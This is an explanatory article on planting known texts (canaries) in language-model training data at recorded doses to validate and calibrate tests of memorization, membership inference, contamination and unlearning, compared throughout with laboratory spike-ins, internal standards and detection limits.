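# Planting known data in pretraining corpora to calibrate safety measurements

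## Why safety measurements of language models need a known reference

Researchers can check their tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by planting known data in a pretraining corpus. They insert prepared texts into the training data a recorded number of times, train the model, and then check whether the test detects those texts. Most of these tests concern safety or privacy. An auditor may want to know whether a model can reproduce private records from its training data, whether exam questions leaked into that data and inflated the model's score, or whether an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge worked.

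When a test finds nothing, the result alone doesn't show whether there was nothing to find or the test was too weak to find it. For example, an auditor might report that a model has not memorized a certain patient's file when the model in fact retains a good deal of it.

This has happened with unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge without training it again from the start. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several unlearning methods, mainly to Meta's open model Llama 3, and accuracy on the targeted facts dropped. They then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the rest. They had picked facts that give no clue to one another. For example, knowing the year of a treaty does not help anyone guess whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the model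 answered correctly after the retraining, the answer must therefore have survived in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For knowledge from pretraining, the retraining brought back at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method they tried, so the first test alone would have greatly overstated how well the unlearning worked.

A stronger test helped here only because the retraining recovered something. If it had recovered nothing, the doubt would have remained, because an even stronger attack might have succeeded. A case where the right answer is already known would settle the matter.

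### Some vocabulary

To build a language model, developers pretrain it on a very large collection of text, called the corpus, adjusting its weights so that it better predicts what comes next. After "the capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Developers often fine-tune the model afterwards, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "memorization" might be split into "memor" and "ization". Developers measure corpora in tokens, and large corpora contain trillions of them.

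Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a text is usually the average over its tokens. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.1. If the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

In the plainest sense, a model has memorized a text if it can reproduce it, for example by completing a line from someone's email signature with the right phone number. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also lists looser definitions. One is counterfactual memorization, which is how much a model's predictions on a text depend on whether it trained on that text. This definition comes closest to what an auditor wants to know, but measuring it requires a second model trained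 without the text, and for most texts nobody has trained one.

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method classifies a text, such as a newspaper article, as training data if the model's loss on it is unusually low. Researchers often grade such a method by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

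Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. If a model was trained on a mathematics exam and its answer key, a score of 90% on that exam is poor evidence of mathematical ability.

In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want the field to keep a strict definition of unlearning. The training data D contains a forget set F, for instance 200 records that a hospital wants removed, and the remaining data, D \ F, is the retain set. Unlearning succeeds to the degree that the resulting model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Yoon and colleagues object that many papers check only whether the model fails to give the expected answers, a test that a model could also pass by refusing every question.

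### Why ordinary models give no ground truth

For an ordinary model, nobody can say how often a fact appeared in training, because the developer may keep the corpus secret, and even in a public corpus a search for exact strings misses other wordings. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, collected 50-token passages that a model completed word for word from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact occurrence from the corpus, and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some passages had near-duplicates that survived the deletion, some overlapped in shorter stretches with other documents, and some were easy to predict anyway, such as counting sequences. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%.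 We therefore have to define what counts as the same text before we can say clearly whether a passage was in the data.

The other missing fact is what the model would have done without the text. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) points out that a low loss on a phrase is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. Any decent model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a lower loss than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in studies that only observe finished models, where it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it appeared many times.

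Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, turn this into a statistical objection. An author who accuses a company of training on her book has to show that her test would rarely flag a model that was not trained on it. Estimating that false-positive rate requires models trained without the book. She has none and cannot train one, because she doesn't know the full corpus or the training procedure and could not afford the run. Unlearning research has the same problem. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), retraining without the forget set is computationally infeasible for modern language models, so researchers fall back on proxy measures.

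Without ground truth, even careful negative results are ambiguous. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters and a public corpus. Outside GitHub code, no attack exceeded an AUC of 0.6, which could mean that the models memorized little or that the attacks were poor. Duan and colleagues gave reasons to think there was little to find: the corpus is huge, the models pass over it about once, and texts inside and outside it share much of their wording. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the outside Wikipedia texts also occur somewhere in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used an attack that needs far more compute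 because it compares the target with many reference models trained for the purpose. It succeeded on models of up to a billion parameters, though its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Some of the earlier failure was therefore probably due to weak attacks, but we can't tell how much, because the two studies used different models and corpora.

### When the date gives the answer away

Researchers have instead labelled examples by date. A model cannot have trained on an article published after its training data ended, so older articles can serve as members and newer ones as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

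The flaw is that members and non-members differ in more than membership. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested a rule that doesn't use a model and labels a text a member if the latest date in it falls before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, this rule identified 52.3% of members, while the best published attack, which does query the model, identified 43.2%. A simple classifier based only on which words occur in the text identified 94.7%.

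Narrowing the time gap can still leave clear differences between the two sets. Another benchmark compares scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. GPT-4 came out in the middle of that March, and the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain its name or a filename tied to a conference deadline that month. Das and colleagues found a rule that doesn't use the model and does at least as well as the best attack on each of the eight datasets they examined. More than a year later, *FiMMIA* (2025) tested newer text and image benchmarks and found severe differences of this kind in most of them. LAION-MI, an image benchmark, was mostly unaffected in those tests, although Das and colleagues had already beaten the best attack on it using only the captions.

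The attacks may still detect whether a text was used in training, but a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show whether an attack does this or has in effect learned to read dates.

### Random assignment and a recorded dose

The remedy is random assignment, as in medical trials. From a pool of similar texts, the researcher randomly selects some as planted items, adds them to the training data, and records the dose of each, usually its number of copies. The rest are held-out items, which the researcher never inserts. Because the selection doesn't depend on date, topic or difficulty, the two groups differ only in what the researcher did to them, apart from chance differences, which statistics can bound.

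Zhang and colleagues show that choosing the planted data at random is enough to limit the false positive rate of a test for whether a model trained on it. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. The site later computes a model's loss on every possible nine-digit number and ranks the numbers from lowest loss to highest. If the model never trained on the article, the choice of number was independent of the model, so the real number is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it is among the k lowest of N candidates is then at most k/N. If the site accuses the developer only when the real number ranks in the lowest 1,000 of a billion, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The site doesn't need a second model or any knowledge of the rest of the corpus.

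That calculation covers only false alarms. To learn how often a test misses items, a researcher has to plant some and count how many the test finds at each dose.

A paired clean model, trained in the same way but without the planted items, is better still. Its behaviour on each item approximates what the planted model would have done without the planting. It also shows whether the planting changed the model's behaviour on the held-out items, which can't be seen by comparing items within one model. For unlearning, it provides a baseline that is otherwise hard to get. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how further training on harmless text tends to revive forgotten content in an unlearned model, while ideally it would revive nothing in a model that never had the content. If both models produce the answer after this training, the training probably taught it. The drawbacks are that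 a pair requires a second training run and that two runs can differ on a few items by chance.

### From canaries to calibration

The practice goes back to *The Secret Sharer*. Carlini and colleagues called their planted items canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. A canary is typically a random or rare string, such as "The random number is 281265017", made so that the researcher can recognise it if the model memorized it. They insert it a chosen number of times, train, and rank it by the model's loss among all the strings that the same lottery could have produced. From the rank they compute exposure:

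exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

A canary of nine random digits has a maximum exposure of about 30, which it reaches when it ranks first. Without memorization, exposure is typically around 1. In one experiment, two training methods gave nearly the same accuracy but very different exposure. With one of them, nine copies of the canary were enough for an attacker to extract it.

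They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. The rarest canaries had no measurable effect. At 10,000 copies, exposure reached about 10, meaning the canary was roughly a thousand times likelier under the model than a random alternative, but this was still far too low to extract it. The response at high counts shows that the test could detect canaries, which makes the null result at low counts informative.

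Canaries then became a standard tool for privacy audits. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) describes the usual design, which is to draw strings from one random pool, insert some as canaries, and withhold others as references. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model included a canary test, and the developers of Apertus, an open model from 2025, also planted canaries. The Hubble models of 2025 extended the idea from random strings to book passages, biographies and test questions, and were paired with clean models. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers insert some test questions at known rates to calibrate detectors of memorization and correct inflated scores.

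### Validating, calibrating, certifying

Researchers plant data for different purposes, and some require much stronger evidence than others. The least demanding is to validate a test by checking whether it separates planted items from held-out ones, and at what dose it begins to. A membership test that cannot detect a passage planted hundreds of times should not be used in an audit.

A test has to be calibrated before its scores can be read as probabilities. Suppose a researcher plants half of a pool of exam questions in a model's training data, and of every 100 questions with a loss near 2.3, 80 turn out to be planted. An auditor can then read a loss of 2.3 as an 80% chance that a question was in the training data. This estimate applies only to questions of the same kind, and only when about half of them leaked, because the probability depends on the share that leaked.

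Certifying a model goes further, because it concerns material that nobody planted, such as patients' real records or knowledge of how to make a nerve agent. Even within privacy, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned models on records that ended in a secret code. When the code also appeared in the input, the models learned to copy it and often could not recall it after it was removed, even if it had been repeated many times in training. When the code did not appear in the input, a few repetitions could be enough for strong memorization. An auditor who planted only records with the code in the input would have declared the training safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low extraction under one protocol is insufficient evidence of low risk under another. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine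 Unlearning* (2026) similarly argues that passing an unlearning benchmark is not by itself evidence that the information is inaccessible.

Hazardous knowledge differs even more from a planted code. It is spread across many documents in different wordings, nobody recorded its dose, and a model may infer some of it from ordinary chemistry. If a test finds every planted text above a certain dose and its scores are well calibrated, does that justify certifying that a model lacks such knowledge?

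## How spike-ins and internal standards calibrate a laboratory measurement

Chemists and biologists face a similar question when they use a prepared sample to judge a real one, and they have precise terms for what can go wrong. They add a known amount of a known substance to a sample, run their usual procedure, and compare the reading with the amount they added. Biologists call the added substance a spike-in.

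### Synthetic RNA in a sequencing run

RNA sequencing measures how active the genes in a tissue are. A cell copies an active gene into RNA molecules called transcripts, and a more active gene generally yields more of them. The laboratory extracts the RNA, removes the kinds it doesn't need, and copies the rest into short DNA fragments. A machine reads millions of these fragments, and software counts the reads that match each gene. Every step loses some molecules, and loses some kinds more than others, so researchers can't convert a read count directly into an amount of RNA.

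In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a meeting that led to the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC). *Evaluation of the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) reference material* (Pine, Munro and colleagues, 2016) reports that the consortium assembled 176 candidate sequences and that NIST now distributes 96 of them. Some come from a common bacterium or a deep-sea microbe and others are synthetic, so they differ greatly from human or animal RNA. Jiang, Schlesinger and colleagues (2011) sequenced the controls alone in *Synthetic spike-in standards for RNA-seq experiments*, and less than 0.01% of the reads matched the human genome. A read that matches a control therefore almost certainly came from the spike-in. Researchers make canaries from rare strings for the same reason.

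The commercial product contains 92 of the control transcripts in two mixtures. *Assessing Technical Performance in Differential Gene Expression Experiments* (Munro, Lund and colleagues, 2014) describes their design. The transcripts form four groups of 23, and the concentrations within each group span a range of about a million to one (2²⁰). Three of the groups differ between Mix 1 and Mix 2, at ratios of 4 to 1, 1 to 2 and 1 to 1.5, while the fourth has the same concentrations in both. If a biologist comparing healthy with diseased tissue adds Mix 1 to one and Mix 2 to the other, the analysis should report a difference for 69 controls and no difference for the other 23.

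Laboratories plot the logarithm of the read count against the logarithm of the concentration. If reads are proportional to concentration, then

log(reads) = log(k) + log(concentration)

which is a straight line with a slope of 1. Jiang and colleagues measured a slope of 0.95, and the relationship held over six orders of magnitude. Such a line also works in reverse, to convert the reads for an ordinary gene into an amount. For a line of fruit-fly cells, they calculated that one copy of a transcript per cell corresponded to a reading of about 4.4, in a unit that corrects for the transcript's length and the total number of reads. By this measure, 44% of the transcripts they detected were rarer than one copy per cell.

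This has become routine. In *Quality control on the frontier*, Paszkiewicz, Farbos and colleagues (2014) describe how their sequencing facility in Exeter spikes 1% of the ERCC mix into each RNA sample, draws the log-log plot and calculates the sample's lower limit of detection.

On some instruments the line bends at both ends. Pine and colleagues also tested the controls on microarrays, an older technology in which RNA sticks to spots on a slide and makes them glow. They fitted the brightness I of a spot at concentration C with

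I = I_max × C / (K + C) + background

The signal levels off at high concentrations, where the spots fill up, and disappears into the background at low ones. To measure the background, Pine and colleagues left one control out of every pool and used its reading as a blank. On one type of array, this absent control looked about as bright as the faintest control they had added.

They also rotated the doses of most controls by dividing them into groups. Each group made up 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% of four different pools, in an order that differed between groups. Each of these controls therefore had its own dose-response curve, and a control that behaved oddly at every dose stood out. With only one dose per control, nobody could have separated the effect of the dose from the effect of the control's sequence.

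### Reading the lower limit

Jiang and colleagues failed to detect six controls even in a run that contained only controls. Five were among the rarest, at no more than 2.5 molecules in every ten million. With so few molecules, even a perfect procedure would have missed some by chance. The sixth was common enough to have a more than 99% chance of being detected. It was one of the shortest controls, and they suspect it was lost in a step that selects fragments by size. More sequencing would help detect the rare controls but probably not the short one.

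A biologist usually wants to know whether a transcript's abundance differs between two samples, which is harder than detecting the transcript. Leshkowitz, Feldmesser and colleagues (2016), in *Using Synthetic Mouse Spike-In Transcripts to Evaluate RNA-Seq Analysis Tools*, added Mix 1 to eight samples of mouse RNA and Mix 2 to eight others, balanced so that only the ERCC controls should differ. The analysis detected the difference for 26 of the 69 controls that differ by design, or 38%. It detected no difference for controls with a concentration below 1 attomole (about 600,000 molecules) per microlitre in the mix. The controls it detected as different weren't always those with the largest differences, so sequence and length probably mattered too.

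They also made 47 spike-ins from mouse genes that were inactive or nearly inactive in these cells. Mouse genes often produce several variants of a transcript that share much of their sequence, so the software has to work out which variant a fragment came from. The ERCC controls don't pose this problem. The mouse spike-ins had to be present at about 100 attomoles per microlitre to be detected accurately.

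The two figures come from different analyses, so they don't show that the foreign controls make sequencing look a hundred times more sensitive than it is. The ERCC comparison had eight samples on each side, the mouse comparisons had two, and the software was different. Results clearly depended on the software and on whether it was used to compare whole genes or variants. Leshkowitz and colleagues ran several analyses on the same samples. When they looked for differences between whole genes, one program found 69% of the true differences among the mouse spike-ins, and 7% of what it flagged was false. When they looked for differences between variants, another program found 40%, and 68% of what it flagged was false. With a longer catalogue of possible variants, the false share rose to 91%.

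Even whether a control is detected at all depends on the software. *How tool combinations in different pipeline versions affect the outcome* (2024) reports that one combination of programs detected all 92 controls in a human dataset, another detected 90, and a newer version of the pipeline detected 87. A detection limit therefore describes the whole procedure, including the analysis.

Munro and colleagues explain why an AUC can't replace such a limit. In a rat experiment, every ratio had an AUC above 0.9, yet some ratios needed a much higher signal than others before a difference could be detected. A more sensitive experiment can also have a lower AUC. In another experiment, deeper sequencing came with a slightly lower AUC because the run picked up more of the rare controls, which are the hardest to classify. They propose instead to report the lowest signal above which the analysis reliably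 detects a given ratio. To find it, they model how the p-value falls as the signal rises, and take the point where the upper edge of a 90% confidence band crosses the significance threshold. One of the twelve laboratories they compared had no such point for the 1 to 1.5 ratio, because its measurements weren't reliable enough at any signal strength.

### Internal standards, isotope dilution and standard addition

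Chemists often need a correction for each individual sample, because they may spill some of it or the instrument may drift during the day. They add a fixed amount of a similar substance, the internal standard, to every sample and measure both. The calculation uses the ratio of the two signals:

signal of target / signal of standard = F × (concentration of target / concentration of standard)

The chemist finds the response factor F by measuring a solution in which both concentrations are known. Suppose that a drug gives 1.25 times the signal of its standard at equal concentrations, so F = 1.25. The chemist adds the standard to a blood sample at 100 nanograms per millilitre and gets a signal of 5,000 for the drug and 8,000 for the standard. The ratio is 0.625, so the drug's concentration is 0.625 / 1.25 × 100 = 50 nanograms per millilitre. If half the sample were lost after mixing, both signals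 would halve and the answer would be the same.

This works only if the two substances suffer the same losses. If the drug sticks to the glass and the standard doesn't, the result will be too low. In isotope dilution the standard is the target molecule itself, with some atoms replaced by a heavier isotope, such as carbon-13 for carbon-12. It behaves almost identically, but a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, can tell the two apart. In the simplest case the natural and heavy forms don't overlap in the measurement, and

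amount of target = amount of standard × (natural signal / heavy signal)

If a chemist adds 10 nanomoles of the heavy form and measures a light-to-heavy ratio of 0.4, the sample contained 4 nanomoles of the light form. The sample and the added material usually contain a little of each other's isotopes, so laboratories also correct for the overlap. Once the two forms have mixed completely, the chemist can lose most of the sample without changing the ratio.

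With standard addition, the chemist splits the sample into portions, adds increasing amounts of the target itself, and sees how fast the signal rises. If the sample contains an unknown concentration C and the chemist adds a, the signal is

S = k × (C + a)

Suppose a water sample gives a signal of 0.30 on its own, 0.50 after an addition of 2 milligrams per litre, and 0.70 after an addition of 4. Each added milligram per litre raises the signal by 0.10, so the sensitivity k is 0.10 and the original concentration C is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 milligrams per litre. In pure water k might have been 0.20, because nothing else in the water weakens the signal. A chemist who used a calibration curve from pure water would then have reported 1.5 milligrams per litre, half the true value. Standard addition avoids this error because it measures k in the sample itself. It doesn't correct for a constant background.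 If another substance contributed 0.10 to each reading, the true concentration would be 2 milligrams per litre, but the method would still give 3.

### Two limits from the spread of blanks

Blank samples, which contain none of the target, rarely all give readings of exactly zero. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* recounts how the chemist Lloyd Currie found in 1968 that his colleagues had no common definition of what they could detect against this background. He applied eight published definitions of the detection limit to one simple radioactivity measurement, and the results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

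Currie separated two quantities that chemists had often run together. The decision limit, L_C, applies to a result: if the signal, after subtraction of the average blank, exceeds L_C, the laboratory reports that the substance is present. The detection limit, L_D, describes what the procedure can do. It is the smallest true signal that will exceed L_C with high probability. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities*, gives the formulas for normally distributed readings:

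L_C = z₁₋α × σ₀

L_D = L_C + z₁₋β × σ_D

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm on a blank, and β is the accepted chance of missing a true signal of size L_D. The standard deviation of the net signal is σ₀ when the substance is absent and σ_D when it is present at the detection limit. With both error rates at 5%, the z values from the normal distribution are both 1.645. If the two standard deviations are also equal, L_C = 1.645σ₀ and L_D = 3.29σ₀.

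Suppose a laboratory tests water for lead. Its readings from many blanks average 10 units, with a standard deviation of 2. The decision limit is 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 units above the average, so the laboratory reports lead whenever a reading exceeds 13.3 units. The detection limit is 6.6 units above the average. If each microgram of lead per litre raises the reading by half a unit, the detection limit corresponds to about 13 micrograms per litre.

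Water with 6.6 micrograms of lead per litre would give an average reading of 13.3, exactly at the threshold, so the laboratory would miss the lead half the time. An older rule had this fault because it set both the threshold and the detection limit at three standard deviations of the blank. This keeps false alarms to about 0.15% but misses half of the samples exactly at the stated detection limit.

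The multipliers depend on the design. If the laboratory runs a single fresh blank with each sample and subtracts it, both readings vary, and the decision and detection limits rise to 2.33 and 4.65 standard deviations of the blank. Having few blanks also raises the limits. If the laboratory had estimated the standard deviation of 2 from only five blanks, the decision limit would rise from 3.3 to 4.3 units, even ignoring the error in their average. The detection limit would be very uncertain, because five readings give only a rough estimate of the true spread. Currie's 95% upper bound for it would be 19.3 units, nearly three times the limit given by the simple formula.

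Currie also warns against reading "not detected" as evidence that the substance is absent. He recommends that laboratories report the estimated value with its uncertainty, even when that value falls below the decision limit.

Medical laboratories call the same two thresholds the limit of blank and the limit of detection. The results depend on which sources of variation the blanks include. For a blood test related to Alzheimer's disease, *PrecivityAD2™ Blood Test* (2024) describes 36 blank measurements spread over two instruments, three days and two batches of reagents. *Nanoplate based digital PCR assay for effective quantification* (2026), on a test for DNA from a tumour virus, used 20 blanks with water in place of the target DNA. These blanks reflect variation in the reaction, but not in the extraction of DNA from blood. Currie considers neglecting the size and variability of the overall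 blank the most serious pitfall, because the calculated detection limit may then be far too low.

### Telling interference from loss

Chemists call everything in a sample other than the target the matrix. In blood plasma it includes salts and fats, which can weaken the target's signal in a mass spectrometer. A low reading may therefore mean that the matrix weakened the signal, or that the extraction lost some of the target. In 2003 Matuszewski and colleagues, chemists at the drug company Merck, published a comparison that separates the two. It uses the same amount of the target in three kinds of sample:

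- A: the target in clean solvent
- B: plasma that the chemist extracts first, adding the target to the extract
- C: plasma to which the chemist adds the target before extraction

From the three signals they calculated

matrix effect = 100% × B / A

recovery = 100% × C / B

process efficiency = 100% × C / A

If the signals from A, B and C are 1,000, 800 and 600, the matrix effect is 80%, where 100% means no effect, so the plasma weakened the signal by a fifth. Recovery is 75%, and process efficiency, the product of the two, is 60%. A laboratory that measured only A and C would know it was getting 60% of the expected signal but not whether to improve the extraction or clean up the extract.

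Matuszewski and colleagues repeated the comparison with plasma from several sources, because a matrix effect is easy to correct only if it stays the same, say at 80%, from patient to patient. With language models, the corresponding question is how the rest of the corpus and the training recipe change the response to the same dose of planted data.

### When the spike-in behaves differently from the sample

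Laboratories usually add ERCC controls to RNA that they have already extracted, so the controls don't measure any RNA lost before that point. If a laboratory recovers 90% of the RNA from liver but only 45% from spleen, the controls can still give perfect results for both. The copies per cell that Jiang and colleagues calculated for fruit flies therefore include only the RNA recovered, which may be less than the cells contained.

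The recorded dose can also be wrong. For *Comprehensive RNA-Seq transcriptomic profiling across 11 organs, 4 ages, and 2 sexes*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2014) spiked 320 rat samples and found very few control reads in two of them, probably because someone had added too little of the control. Pine and colleagues excluded seven of their controls after discovering that each was the complementary strand of the intended sequence. Their microarrays were not designed to detect that strand.

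A larger dispute concerns normalization, the rescaling that makes different samples comparable. If every sample received the same amount of spike-in, a biologist could in principle rescale each one until the spike-ins matched. In *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014) wrote that this requires two conditions: the biological difference under study must not affect the spike-in counts, and technical disturbances must affect spike-ins and genes alike. They found that neither condition held. In zebrafish, the share of reads from spike-ins was consistently higher in treated fish than in untreated fish. In two untreated samples, where most genes should have been equally active, the spike-ins differed so much from the genes that rescaling to match the spike-ins would have made genes in general look more active in one sample.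 They concluded that the ERCC controls were not reliable enough for standard normalization.

Differences between samples can explain some of the variation. In a comparison of two commercial RNA samples, Risso and colleagues found it troubling that the spike-ins took a larger share of reads in the sample from human brain. Munro and colleagues analysed the same two materials and attribute the difference to the brain sample's lower proportion of messenger RNA, the kind that most such studies measure. After the laboratory removes the other kinds, less of the brain sample is left, so the same amount of spike-in makes up a larger part of it. *cdev* (2021), which drew on data from five species, likewise argues that raw spike-in counts are expected to fluctuate and that this does not invalidate the controls. These explanations reasonably answer the complaint about fluctuating shares, but they don't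 resolve the problem with simple rescaling in the two untreated zebrafish samples.

Risso and colleagues did find a way to use the spike-ins. Their method, RUV, estimates hidden technical factors from the controls and adjusts each gene separately for their effects. With spike-ins as the controls, it gave reasonable results, though it did better with a larger set of ordinary genes that seemed not to change. *Assessment of Single Cell RNA-Seq Normalization Methods* (2017) compared seven methods on 120 sequencing runs, and those that modelled the ERCC controls performed significantly better. *Transcriptome-wide profiling of acute stress induced changes in ribosome occupancy level* (2023) studied a case in which stress shifted the measurements for many genes at once. Ordinary scaling produced many false positives, while RUV with spike-ins preserved the expected shift. But these spike-ins varied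 between manufacturing batches and understated the true ratios, so the study used them only for relative changes. Spike-ins seem more dependable for comparing samples than for measuring absolute amounts.

Munro and colleagues traced one failure to the design of the controls. Many laboratories isolate messenger RNA by catching the long tail of repeated adenine units at its end. The ERCC controls have short tails of about 20 to 26 units, which the consortium had intended for a different step. In laboratories that caught RNA by its tail, particular controls consistently read above or below the line. Laboratories that removed the unwanted RNA did not see this. The deviations appeared even when a laboratory caught the controls by their tails with no other RNA present, so the matrix did not cause them. A biologist who used these controls to correct measurements of real transcripts could therefore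 add an error to measurements that did not have it.

### Testing commutability

Clinical chemists call a reference material commutable if different measurement methods respond to it in the same way as they do to patient samples. Manufacturers often freeze-dry the materials, add preservatives or use purified proteins, and any of these can change how a method responds.

A laboratory can get wrong results from a reference material even when the value on its label is exact. Suppose the material contains exactly 100 units of a hormone. An older method reads 100 and a newer one reads 80. The two methods agree on patients' blood, and the newer one reads low only on the processed material. If the laboratory raises all the newer method's results by 25% to match the label, it will overstate every patient's hormone level by 25%.

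To check for this, chemists measure a few dozen patient samples with both methods and plot one result against the other. They fit a line and draw a band around it that should contain, for instance, 95% of further patient samples. Then they measure the reference material with both methods, and it passes for that pair if its point falls inside the band. If patient samples usually fall within 5 units of a line of perfect agreement, the hormone material, with readings of 100 and 80, clearly fails.

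This test requires knowing only how the two methods relate on real samples, not the true concentration in any patient's blood. But when the methods agree poorly on patient samples, the band is wide and almost any material falls inside it, so some protocols set the largest acceptable difference in advance. A pass also applies only to the methods compared, since a third method may respond differently to the same material.

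### Laboratory terms and their counterparts in language models

Most of these ideas carry over to planted data, but doses are harder to change after the fact. A chemist can dilute a sample and repeat the measurement if the reading is off the scale, or split the sample for standard addition. Researchers can't reduce the number of times a trained model has already seen a text. They can add copies in later training, but those copies come at a different time and change the model in other ways too. Researchers must therefore choose the doses before training, and can give different items different doses in the same run, much as Pine and colleagues did with their pools.

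| Laboratory | Language model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-in at a known concentration | Planted item at a recorded dose | Close, if no other text in the corpus repeats the item |
| Blank | Held-out item | Close for random strings; looser for ordinary text, which may overlap with the corpus |
| Sample without spike-in | Paired clean model | Fairly close, but two training runs also differ by chance |
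| Isotope-labelled standard | Planted item similar to the real text | Loose: a text can't be identical to another and still be distinguishable from it |
| Standard addition | Models trained with increasing numbers of copies | Loose: each added dose needs another training run |
| Decision limit | Score threshold set from held-out items | Close |
| Detection limit | Lowest dose that a test reliably tells apart from zero | Close, for one kind of item and one training recipe |
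| Matrix effect | Effect of the remaining corpus and the training recipe | Loose: training has no equivalent of clean solvent |
| Recovery | Share of planted copies left after filtering and removal of duplicates | Close, if the researcher can inspect the final training data |
| Commutability | Whether planted items, including hazard proxies, respond to tests as real knowledge does | Loose: real knowledge doesn't come in separate samples |

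## Choosing what to plant

Researchers have planted random numbers, passages from old books, invented people and exam questions. An item should be easy to score and resemble the material that the audit is about, such as patients' records or dangerous knowledge, but few items meet both requirements well.

### Random strings

A random string can measure verbatim memorization, usually through its exposure, which depends on its rank among all the strings the random draw could have produced. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) used 20 copies of each canary and reported the highest exposure among ten canaries. A canary that the model never trained on typically scores about 1, but the best of ten such canaries would typically score about 4 by luck. The right baseline is therefore the highest exposure among ten held-out strings.

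Planted random strings are easy to find and remove because they are both repeated and very hard to predict. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared how often short sequences occur in a corpus with how badly another model predicts them, and the random strings stood out clearly.

Canaries that look unlike normal text also work badly when the auditor sees only what a model writes. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied models that companies fine-tune on private data and then use to generate synthetic data for release. Such canaries had little influence on the output, and a model may memorize one, such as "281265017", without ever writing it.

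Some random strings occur in web text without being planted. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) uses SSH keys (which let a user log in to a remote computer), cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format to serve as held-out items, without retraining the model, but can't choose how often each string appears in the training data.

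For fine-tuning audits, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes using a language model to write canaries at high temperature, which makes it pick unlikely words more often. The resulting text should be text to which the model under test assigns low probability, but it should resemble ordinary writing more than a random string does.

### Which tokens a model memorizes best

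Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned ten models with up to about 3 billion parameters on a set of chats. They made each canary by appending a secret, usually a single token, to an ordinary conversation, and then looked for the canaries with the simple loss test. The table shows the median share of canaries the test found across the ten models, at a 1% false positive rate.

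| Secret | Training on the secret only | Training on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 22.6% | 1.1% |
| One of the rarest tokens in the data | 31.6% | 4.6% |
| Pair of tokens that rarely occur together | 37.0% | 9.2% |
| Token that the model considers least likely | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| New token, used nowhere else | 47.8% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning often uses the method in the middle column, while pretraining uses the one on the right. In the setting closer to pretraining, a single random token was almost worthless, because the detection rate was close to the 1% expected from a useless test. Longer secrets were easier to detect. On the smallest GPT-2 model, trained on the secret only, using eight random tokens instead of one raised detection from 4% to 25%.

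New tokens did best overall, though on one Llama model the test found 28% of the canaries with new tokens and 44% of those with random ones. Only a developer can add a new token to a model's vocabulary.

Panda and colleagues argue that developers who plant random tokens will systematically underestimate how much their models leak, because attackers look for whatever is easiest to extract. This is a good argument for worst-case audits. But if an auditor wants to know how well a model remembers ordinary emails, a canary chosen to be memorable will lead to an overestimate.

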